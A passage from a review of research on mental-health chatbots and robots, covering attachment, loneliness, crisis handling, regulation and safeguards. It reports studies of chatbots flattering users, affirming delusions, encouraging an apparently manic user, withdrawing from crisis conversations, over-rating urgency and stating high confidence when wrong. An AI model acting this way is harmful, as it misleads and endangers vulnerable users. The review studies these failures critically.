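Someone who does a CBT exercise with a chatbot every evening uses it frequently, but that is nothing to worry about if she sleeps better and starts seeing her friends again. Her use becomes overreliance if the chatbot takes the place of her friends or a doctor's appointment and she ends up worse off. Misplaced trust means trusting a chatbot with something it can't do reliably, and it can happen in a single conversation. For example, a first-time user might ask whether he can stop taking his antidepressants and act on a wrong answer.

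Researchers usually measure how long people use a chatbot, or whether they miss it, because both are easy to record, but neither is the same as harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Few people would worry about a daily word game, so chatting with a chatbot every day isn't worrying in itself.

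Misplaced trust is harder to study because researchers have to measure both how much people trust a chatbot with a task and how reliable it is at that task, which they rarely do.

### What might make a chatbot hard to give up

Constant availability may make people depend on chatbots too much. Patients in therapy are supposed to need their therapist less as they learn to manage alone, and weekly appointments give them six days in between to practise. Cavalera and colleagues worry that a chatbot available day and night encourages "fast-food psychotherapy" instead. This is plausible, but the brain-imaging evidence they cite comes from social media and gaming. An instant reply may also greatly help someone who wakes in a panic at three in the morning. A trial could test whether constant availability increases dependence by giving some users round-the-clock access and others set hours.

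The evidence on human-like warmth is better. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered an LLM's internal calculations to produce five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed feelings and behaved as if it wanted a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

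On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the warmer versions of the chatbot felt 10 points better understood than people who used the colder ones, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They relied on the chatbot only slightly more (2.7 points). Their emotional health was the same, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat cooler than that version, but closer to it than to the other four.

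The warmer versions also became less engaging over the month, while people grew to like the colder ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people may go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. They sorted participants into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and 23% showed the addiction-like pattern. Random ups and downs could put about a quarter of people in each group, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern.

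In two studies, giving a chatbot information about its users had little or no effect on how attached they became to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but no more so with the versions that had information about them. Kirk and colleagues also gave some participants a chatbot with memory and found little effect on attachment. Both studies were short, and people may find it harder to leave a chatbot that can refer back to several years of their lives.

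A chatbot's tendency to agree with the user may matter more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

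The effect is small (d = 0.20), and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the finding needs replicating. It is still worth taking seriously because developers who build what users prefer will tend to build agreeable chatbots. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% wanted to keep talking to the agreeable one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them and was easy to talk to than to praise its advice.

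According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people also trusted an agreeable AI more and thought they were more likely to use it again. Expecting to use an AI again is much weaker than what people usually mean by dependence.

### Does heavy use make people lonely?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial on this question, a collaboration between OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

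On average, participants spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user spent 28. Those who spent longer were lonelier by the end, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, after the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

But nobody randomly assigned people to heavy or light use, so the cause is unclear. Chatbots may make people lonelier by replacing time with friends, or people who are already lonely may use chatbots more. Something else, such as moving to a new city, could also cause both. Adjusting for starting scores helps only with differences that existed at the start. If a participant's marriage broke up in the second week, she might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and her results would look like evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

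Random assignment did allow a fair test of voices and topics. In the March 2025 version of the paper, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and less dependence than open-ended ones. But the abstract of the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

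The earlier results compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, and this probably weakened the benefit of random assignment. Voice users talked for longer on average than text users, so six minutes a day was typical for a voice user but unusually long for a text user. Comparing people who used the chatbot for six minutes a day therefore means comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users.

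The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

#### Studies that followed people for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

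These results fit a vicious circle in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use deepens loneliness. But the evidence for each half comes from a different measure, and a single question is a crude way to assess isolation. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

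Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, attracts people who want company, so harm should be easier to find there. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 of its American users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those still heavily involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. We would expect this pattern if chatbots were taking time away from friends.

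The links were weak, however. Chatbot use one standard deviation above average was linked, through reduced contact with people, to well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with well-being, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced friends or replaced friends people had already lost. Nearly two thirds of the original group didn't return for that survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website, and adjusting for this can't fully make up for the missing people.

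Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, which is another reason not to judge people by their hours of use. The size of a person's social network, how prone they were to worry, and whether their use was causing problems were more informative.

#### A chatbot or a stranger

Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9%, 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports.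 The chatbot helped no more than the journal.

The stranger had an advantage because another new student might become a friend, and people have that advantage in real life too. Nothing in the study suggests that the chatbot made anyone lonelier, though it was a poor substitute for company.

### Do chatbots replace human help or lead to it?

ChatGPT changed whom people said they wanted to confide in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed the 981 people from the OpenAI and MIT trial. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues.

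| Conversations during the month | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the researchers randomly assigned the topics, this is good evidence that confiding in ChatGPT makes people more willing to confide in it again. The groups differed at the start, but the result held after adjustment for that. However, 72% of those who had discussed personal matters would still choose a human, and the researchers didn't record whom they actually turned to afterwards. The results also leave out some of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because the researchers excluded those who missed too many daily conversations or surveys.

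Shi and colleagues found a similar shift after only five minutes. In two experiments, 944 people described a recent emotional experience to an AI or to another participant assigned to be supportive. Of those who talked to the AI, 70% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who talked to a person. The human supporters were untrained strangers, so the result doesn't show that people would give up a friend or a therapist for an AI. People rated the AI above the stranger only if they had originally asked for an AI.

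After five days of AI advice, most groups in the DeepMind study were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this chatbot seemed more obviously a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person. The study had no group that went without AI, so it is hard to be sure that the advice caused the drop.

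Chatbots may also lead people to human care. Cavalera and colleagues describe a trial by Sharp and colleagues with 60 people, in which 93% of those who used a chatbot entered care within three months, compared with 70% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, the difference is about seven people. The result is encouraging, but the difference could easily shrink in a larger trial. In Limbic's observational study in the NHS, described earlier, patients who used the chatbot between therapy sessions also attended more sessions.

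These findings don't necessarily conflict. Sharp's participants and the NHS patients had access to treatment, and the chatbot was a step towards it. A person talking to a general chatbot at home may not have that access. Where professionals are scarce, or people don't feel that they need treatment, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. Substitution is riskiest for people who could see a therapist and would benefit from it, but put it off because the chatbot makes them feel slightly better.

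### What people tell a machine, and what they assume about it

Many people turn to a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them. In three experiments by Shi and colleagues, 1,894 people compared sharing an emotional experience with an AI and with a stranger. They expected more emotional support from the stranger (d = 0.43) but also much more judgement (d = 0.71). Depending on the experiment, 63% to 76% chose the AI.

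Being more open with an automated coach can help people, because a therapist can't treat a problem that a patient is too ashamed to mention. Robots may encourage this openness too. *Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* (Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes, 2022) describes a study by Akiyoshi and colleagues in which people who talked about their problems with a robot revealed more, and felt less angry, than people who had no robot. It also cites research in which a robot seemed better at identifying possible problems with children's well-being than questionnaires filled in by the children or their parents. Identifying more problems is useful only if they are real, which a clinician would have to check.

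Zhang and colleagues found that the Character.AI users who were disclosing the most after a year had slightly lower well-being. Disclosure tends to go with better well-being in human relationships, where the listener often confides something in return. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack" that briefly eases loneliness without meeting the underlying need. It is equally possible that people confide more when they are having a bad year.

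Confiding also depends on trust that the conversation will stay private. Shi's participants thought an AI would be slightly more confidential than a stranger (d = 0.17), and those who chose the AI thought so more strongly (d = 0.51). That is a reasonable guess when the stranger is someone from the internet, but it would usually be wrong for a therapist, because therapists have a professional duty of confidentiality and the makers of general chatbots normally don't. In the ChatGPT trial, software sorted consenting participants' messages by topic and searched them for signs of loneliness and emotional need. Any company that keeps the conversations could do the same analysis.

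People can also misjudge what a chatbot knows about them. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people whose chatbot had no memory rated it 13 points out of 100 more personalised if it was warm than if it was not. Some users of the robot Blossom also thought it had a memory when it did not. Someone who wrongly believes a coach remembers what she has told it may not mention again that she has stopped taking her medication.

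Akbulut and colleagues tested misplaced trust more directly. After the last conversation, people listed unusual uses for a household object with help from the AI, which made some impossible suggestions. Participants believed their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Those whose chatbot had memory or their profile accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others. Memory doesn't seem to make people more gullible about household objects within a week. Health advice is a harder test because errors are less obvious and people may be desperate for an answer.

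Labels can also encourage misplaced trust. Cavalera and colleagues recommend avoiding terms such as "AI therapist" unless the provider explains them, because users may expect the skills and responsibilities of a licensed professional.

### Robots, privacy and deception

The three Cambridge studies that Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes bring together were small, with 11, 20 and 5 participants, but they included professional coaches as well as users. Participants thought a robot coach would be easier to access than a human one and would not judge them. Their reservations included privacy and the robot's lack of humanness.

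Privacy is a bigger problem for a robot than for a text chatbot. A robot that responds to faces and voices has to record them, as the one in the VITA study did, and may also record anyone else who walks into the room. An employee with a robot coach at work has good reason to ask whether her manager could see what it collects. People may also confide less in a robot if they have to speak aloud. In the ChatGPT trial, people revealed more by typing than by talking, perhaps because nobody could overhear them.

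A robot's body might also make people more attached to it, as some students' affection for Blossom suggests. But attachment alone doesn't show that people rely on a robot too much, and nobody has run a robot trial close in size to the chatbot trials.

Another risk is that robots will replace people because robots are cheaper. A care home that bought the robot seal Paro to cut staff time would remove part of the treatment that researchers tested, because staff usually ran the sessions.

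#### Is it wrong to let someone think a robot cares?

Critics of robot pets object that they work by deception. A woman with dementia may stroke a robot seal because she thinks it is alive and enjoys her company. Her pleasure then rests on a false belief that other people arranged for her to have, and it is worse that she can't easily discover the truth. There is a similar concern about children. A child who thinks a robot likes her may confide in it as she would in a friend, and may come to expect friends to be as patient and undemanding as the robot.

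Defenders reply that comfort matters more than accuracy for someone who is frightened and can no longer follow an explanation. Carers already make this choice when they don't correct a resident who thinks her late husband is at work. And some people may not be deceived. Children love teddy bears without thinking they are alive, and a person with dementia may just like how the seal feels and sounds.

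The argument depends partly on whether residents must be deceived to be comforted. They may not need to be, since the working seal in the Australian trial described earlier had no clear advantage over a plush one in improving residents' mood or calming them. If a soft toy does nearly as much good, comfort is a weak reason to make a robot seem alive. Staff could also avoid much of the problem by telling residents that the seal is a robot and seeing whether they still want it.

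Adults without dementia can form such beliefs too. After four weeks, people who had talked to a warm chatbot scored about 5 points higher out of 100 than the others on belief that AI is conscious, although most still didn't believe it. They all knew that they were talking to an AI, so a disclaimer alone may do little to change how a person feels about a machine that behaves as if it cares.

### When the service ends

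Companies can withdraw an automated coach for reasons unrelated to its users, as happened when Woebot closed in 2025. Embodied, the American company behind Moxie, a talking robot for children, announced in December 2024 that it was shutting down after losing its funding. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so families faced having a robot that could no longer talk to their child.

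Changing a chatbot can hurt its users as much as shutting it down. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Laestadius and colleagues in which users of the companion chatbot Replika reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly altered or ended their relationship with it. The users studied had become emotionally dependent, so the research doesn't show how common such reactions are.

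Kirk and colleagues measured a milder version in ordinary adults. Sadness about conversations ending rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. People who had talked to it for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate study who had talked to it once. Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness, but those who said goodbye were much sadder about parting (66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who didn't).

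Therapists also leave their patients when they retire, move away or fall ill, but they are normally expected to warn them, prepare them for the ending and refer them to someone else. A company closing a chatbot could do much the same by giving several months' notice, letting users keep their records and directing them to other help. How much users lose also depends on what they used the service for. Someone who learned from Woebot how to question an anxious thought can keep doing so without the app, but someone who relied on a chatbot for companionship loses it when the service closes.

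## What happens when an automated coach gets it wrong, and who is responsible?

In tests, the best current chatbots make far fewer dangerous mistakes than older ones, but they still do worse in long conversations and with people who have lost touch with reality. Nobody knows how many users come to harm. Who is responsible often depends on what the company claims its product is for.

### Missing a crisis

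Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, break a safe reply to a suicidal person into five parts. The chatbot should recognize the warning sign, ask directly about suicidal thoughts, guide the person to human help, stay supportive without reinforcing the suicidal thinking, and be open about its limits as an AI. The researchers score a false alarm as a smaller fault than a missed sign. They work for Spring Health, a mental health company, and based their approach on clinical guidelines because no universal standard exists for chatbots.

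The clearest comparison with therapists is in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. In one, the person mentioned a recent setback and asked a factual question that a therapist would recognise as a warning. Sixteen therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. All the LLMs scored below 80%, even with instructions based on clinical guidelines, and five publicly available therapy or support chatbots averaged about 50%.

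Ten messages are too few to rank the chatbots, and the models are now old. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 newer models in 125 configurations, which differed in their instructions and settings. Each configuration had the same 200 conversations with simulated patients, most of whom were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The patients revealed their problems gradually, over as many as 20 turns. An LLM scored the replies after the researchers had checked that its scores matched clinicians' ratings, which they did 94% of the time.

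Nearly every model avoided gross errors of judgement, with an average score of 99.8 out of 100. They did worse at exploring the risk, which includes finding out how immediate it is and what might protect the person. Scores for exploration averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22 to 93. A weak model might therefore sound kind and suggest a helpline without learning that the person is in danger tonight. The best models scored above 95 on a measure that combined judgement and exploration.

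No therapist took the K-Bench test, so a score of 95 doesn't show that a model is as safe as a therapist. The scoring also left out steps, such as making a safety plan, that a conversation didn't reach before the limit. The researchers checked the simulated patients only against real users who were not at risk. Two of the researchers list a company, Kivira Health, as their affiliation.

Chatbots can also misjudge how urgent a case is. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), each chatbot read 112 invented cases and chose between routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate help. Of the 415 ratings of emergencies, 23 (5.5%) were too low, always by one level. In these cases, the chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but gave the absence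 of suicidal intent or violence as a reason not to call it an emergency.

The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent, and the chatbots correctly rated only about a fifth of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Some of these cases are hard for people too, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Too much caution is safer than too little, but it has drawbacks. If a chatbot sends someone to an emergency department for an ordinary bad week, that person may take a place that someone else needs and may ignore the advice next time.

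The test was also easier than real life because each message contained all the relevant facts, in about 560 words. A real person may write two lines and leave out the most important fact. The K-Bench results suggest that some chatbots would not ask for it.

A chatbot can also fail by withdrawing from a conversation. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a study by Santos and colleagues in which few of six leading LLMs consistently gave practical support or kept a crisis conversation open. A later study by Judd and colleagues found that one model became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicidal thinking. A refusal protects the company from blame for a harmful reply, but a person who has just confided in a chatbot may take it as rejection.

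### Agreeing with a delusion

In the 2025 comparison with therapists, the LLMs had the most trouble with delusions. Two leading models responded appropriately only about 45% of the time. One test message came from a person who believed he was dead, a rare but known delusion. No LLM told him he was alive, and one therapy chatbot sympathised with his "difficult feelings after passing away". A therapist might not contradict him bluntly either, but would avoid affirming the delusion.

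LLMs tend to agree with their users, which is especially dangerous when a user's beliefs are false. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using transcripts from eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation in which the chatbot had behaved badly and had newer models each write their own reply to every user message.

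In the original conversations, 86% of the replies in the relevant stretches showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. That comparison overstates the improvement because the researchers had picked the worst stretches. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the figure was 50%. The fall from 50% to 16% is a fairer measure of progress, and it is still large.

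Other recent models did much worse. One version of Grok 4.20 showed delusional behaviour in about 70% of its replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64%. Neither larger nor newer models were reliably safer.

Chatbots did worse in long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. Most safety tests use much shorter conversations, so they probably make chatbots look safer than they are for the heaviest users. The percentages are uncertain because the LLM that scored the replies agreed with human raters only 78% of the time. The test also began with conversations that had already gone wrong, so it can show whether a model will pull someone back from a delusion but not whether it would have led them into one.

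In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how conversations go wrong. They had an LLM play 30 kinds of vulnerable user and try to draw unsafe replies from nine chatbots, in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Concerning behaviour was most common with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and it grew as the conversations went on. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, with Grok again the exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got close to the best possible score.

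Much of the harm came from behaviour that would normally be helpful. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has hardly slept for a week, has never felt better and is about to put his savings into a new business. Enthusiasm would suit a friend who was nervous about changing jobs, but this man may be manic, and encouragement could cost him his savings. A program that checks each reply for harmful words would not flag that encouragement. The same chatbots showed much less concerning behaviour with simulated users who were mentally healthy, so a trial with healthy volunteers could easily miss this failure.

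The results from simulated users are close to a worst case, because the LLM playing the user was trying to cause a failure. Real users usually don't do that, though someone who badly wants a chatbot to confirm a belief may push just as hard.

### Stigma and confident bad advice

Moore, Grabb and colleagues also gave LLMs short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, and asked questions from an American survey on stigma, such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%. Neither gave stigmatising answers about a person with only everyday troubles. Stigma was generally worse towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards those with depression.

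An LLM's answer about whether it would want someone as a neighbour may not predict how it would treat a patient. But stigma in human clinicians is associated with worse care and wrong diagnoses, so the result is a reason to check real conversations. In K-Bench, the newer models did consistently well on cultural competence and supportive conversation.

Bad advice is more dangerous when it sounds certain. In the triage study, Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the chatbots how confident they were in each answer. The chatbots reported high confidence 96% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies whose urgency they rated too low. Users therefore can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to decide when to get a second opinion.

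### The same model in a different app

A model that is safe in its maker's own app may be less safe in another company's product, because the maker's app may add filters and instructions that other developers don't get. Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell developers direct access to their models, and many therapy apps, games and robots depend on that access.

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times through the public website and 100 times through developer access. Clinicians had already rated how risky each question would be to answer. The models directly answered the riskiest questions 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through developer access. For the next level of risk, the figures were 48%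 and 80%.

A direct answer isn't always wrong, since someone who asks for help with suicidal thoughts should get it. The developer tests also used no added instructions, which a careful company would write. But the results show that a small company can't assume that using the same model as ChatGPT makes its app as safe. The same is true of a robot that runs on an LLM.

Telling a model to act therapeutically doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Vowels and colleagues compared 61 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether the model had been given such instructions. The instructions improved safety scores in 24 pairs and lowered them in 37. One weak model gained 18 points, while another lost six. Letting models reason for longer before replying didn't help on average. Developers therefore have to test the exact version they plan to release and retest it after every change.

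### How often do people come to harm?

Audits show what a chatbot can say, but not how often real people see such replies or what happens to those people afterwards. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers for *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and could not find those rates. They list 22 types of harm, including false information, emotional dependence and the sudden closure of a service, drawn from 32 papers that made arguments but did not collect data. Poor protection of private data was mentioned most often, in 13 of those papers.

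Of the 29 studies of chatbots used for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented messages, and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots. Six of the seven papers on "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions linked to chatbot use, were theoretical. Diel and colleagues also point out that a user may ignore a bad reply. Their review deliberately left out benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

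Small trials can easily miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000. A trial with 106 users, the number who received Therabot, would have about a 90% chance of including no cases. Researchers would need about 3,000 users to be 95% sure of seeing at least one. In a service with a million users, the same rate would mean 1,000 people seriously harmed.

Excluding people at risk makes the problem worse. If a chatbot harms only people who are suicidal or psychotic, a trial that excludes them will record no harm, however many people it recruits. The Therabot trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and the Stockholm trial also excluded people at significant risk of suicide. These exclusions were sensible, but they mean neither trial can show how safe the system would be for the people left out.

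According to Bentley and colleagues, OpenAI reported that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. That figure shows how many vulnerable people use it, but not whether it helped or harmed them. People in crisis may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night, and some may be safer as a result. To measure its effect, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without a chatbot and compare how many get worse.

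#### Therapists harm people too

In *Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment* (Crawford and colleagues, 2016), 763 of 14,587 patients (5.2%) surveyed at 184 psychological services in England and Wales reported lasting bad effects from their treatment. Milder effects are much more common. In *Negative effects of psychotherapy* (Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues, 2021), 57% of 244 Germans interviewed, all of whom had been in therapy in the previous six years, reported at least one negative effect that they blamed on the treatment. About 17% had felt hurt or violated by something their therapist said.

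Patients can't always tell whether therapy caused their problems, so comparison groups are better evidence. In 38 trials covered by *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, 6% of the young people who had therapy got clearly worse, compared with 13% of those in control groups. Therapy therefore seems to have prevented more deterioration than it caused. Chatbot makers have not yet produced comparable evidence for people at high risk.

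### What safeguards do, step by step

The trials with the best results surrounded their chatbots with protections that many products lack.

Researchers first screen people for suicidal thoughts, psychosis and other dangers, and direct those who need more help elsewhere. A company can ask the same questions when someone signs up, but people may lie to get access, and someone who is well at sign-up may become suicidal months later. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the danger often builds over days or weeks, so a single check at the start isn't enough.

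Checks can continue during use through crisis detection. In the Therabot trial, a second model read the conversations for signs of crisis, and software did a similar job for Kai, the chatbot in the Israeli trial. Because crises are rare among all users, most alarms can be false even when a detector is fairly accurate. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress. At that rate, a detector that catches 95% of people in crisis and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would correctly flag 1,425 people among a million users and miss 75. It would also flag about 50,000 people who were not in crisis, so only one alarm in 36 would be real.

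Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms, but it also means missing more people. A better solution is for the chatbot to respond to a possible warning sign by asking directly whether the person is thinking of suicide, because the answer will settle many of the doubtful cases. This is why the weakness that K-Bench found in exploring risk is so serious.

The next step is to hand the user over to a person. Most general chatbots can show the number of a crisis line, but they usually can't confirm who or where the user is, contact a local service, or check that help arrived. A therapist can phone a relative, arrange an urgent appointment and call again the next day. For Kai, clinicians reviewed what the software flagged. Vowels and colleagues argue that any clinical service needs to decide in advance who responds to an alarm and when a clinician takes over responsibility. It also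 needs a policy on acting against a user's wishes, because a police visit prompted by a false alarm can itself cause harm.

Finally, a person can read the messages. In Stockholm a psychologist read every comment before the patient saw it and could stop a bad one. Therabot's clinicians read its messages after it had sent them, which is faster for the user but means that a mistake may do harm before anyone corrects it. They corrected its replies 13 times, about once for every eight users. At that rate, a service with a million users and no reviewers would leave more than 100,000 such mistakes uncorrected, though newer models may well make fewer.

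Reading everything is expensive, which is one reason companies leave this step out. Even if staff checked only the flagged users in the example above and spent five minutes on each, a service with a million users would need more than 4,000 hours of staff time each time the detector ran. A trial with all these protections is evidence for the chatbot and the protections together, so a company that sells the chatbot without them can't rely on the trial to show that its product is safe.

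### Who has to answer for the harm?

A licensed therapist who makes a serious mistake can lose her licence, and her patient can sue her for failing to meet professional standards. A chatbot isn't licensed, but if a psychologist approves its messages, as in Stockholm, she takes on much of the usual responsibility. If nobody approves them, the company is responsible, under rules that depend on where the user lives and how the company describes the product.

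#### American state laws

In August 2025, Illinois passed one of the strictest laws on AI in therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work and to draft treatment plans that they then review, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The act doesn't cover peer support, religious counselling or self-help materials that make no claim to be therapy.

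Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, bars companies from offering AI designed to provide professional mental health care or from claiming that their AI can provide it. Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. Its HB 452 requires them to disclose that they are AI, limits advertising in their conversations and restricts what companies can do with users' health information.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. They must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has a similar law, without the special rules for children.

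A ban on AI therapy stops a company from selling a chatbot as a therapist, but it may do little for someone who confides in a general chatbot not sold as one. Rules on crisis procedures are more likely to cover that person, if the chatbot legally counts as a companion. These rules don't guarantee that the procedures work, and the audits suggest that some would fail in long conversations.

#### Medical devices and the "wellness" label

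In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves low-risk "general wellness" products alone if they only promote a healthy lifestyle. A company that says its chatbot treats depression therefore needs to satisfy the FDA, but may not have to if it says a nearly identical chatbot helps people manage stress.

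The wellness label changes a company's obligations, but Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people still discuss mental health crises with wellness apps that were never meant for that purpose. In a way, the label also penalises honesty, because a company that runs a good trial and advertises the result as a treatment takes on more rules than one that tests nothing and promises calm. The rule sensibly spares the FDA from reviewing every meditation timer, but a chatbot that can discuss anything, including suicide, is harder to call low-risk.

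In November 2025, the FDA's digital health advisers discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not authorised any by then.

The United Kingdom and the European Union also start from the maker's stated purpose when deciding whether software is a medical device. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency treats mental health software as a device if it has a medical purpose and does more than simple tasks such as displaying information. EU rules normally require software that informs treatment decisions to be approved by an outside body before sale. In both places, a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose can fall outside the device rules, even if millions of people use it for support.

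#### Professional advice

In its 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warns people not to use chatbots and wellness apps as a substitute for care from a qualified professional. The World Health Organization has also warned about using LLM chatbots for mental health, according to Diel and colleagues. Cavalera and colleagues recommend that clinicians strictly supervise any use in treatment. They also raise the problem of what to do when a patient admits to a crime. Therapists have professional and legal rules on when to break confidentiality, but it is far less clear what a chatbot company should do.

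Advice of this kind binds professionals at most. It can't stop people from using an app at home, and it does little to help those who have no professional to see.

#### Lawsuits over deaths

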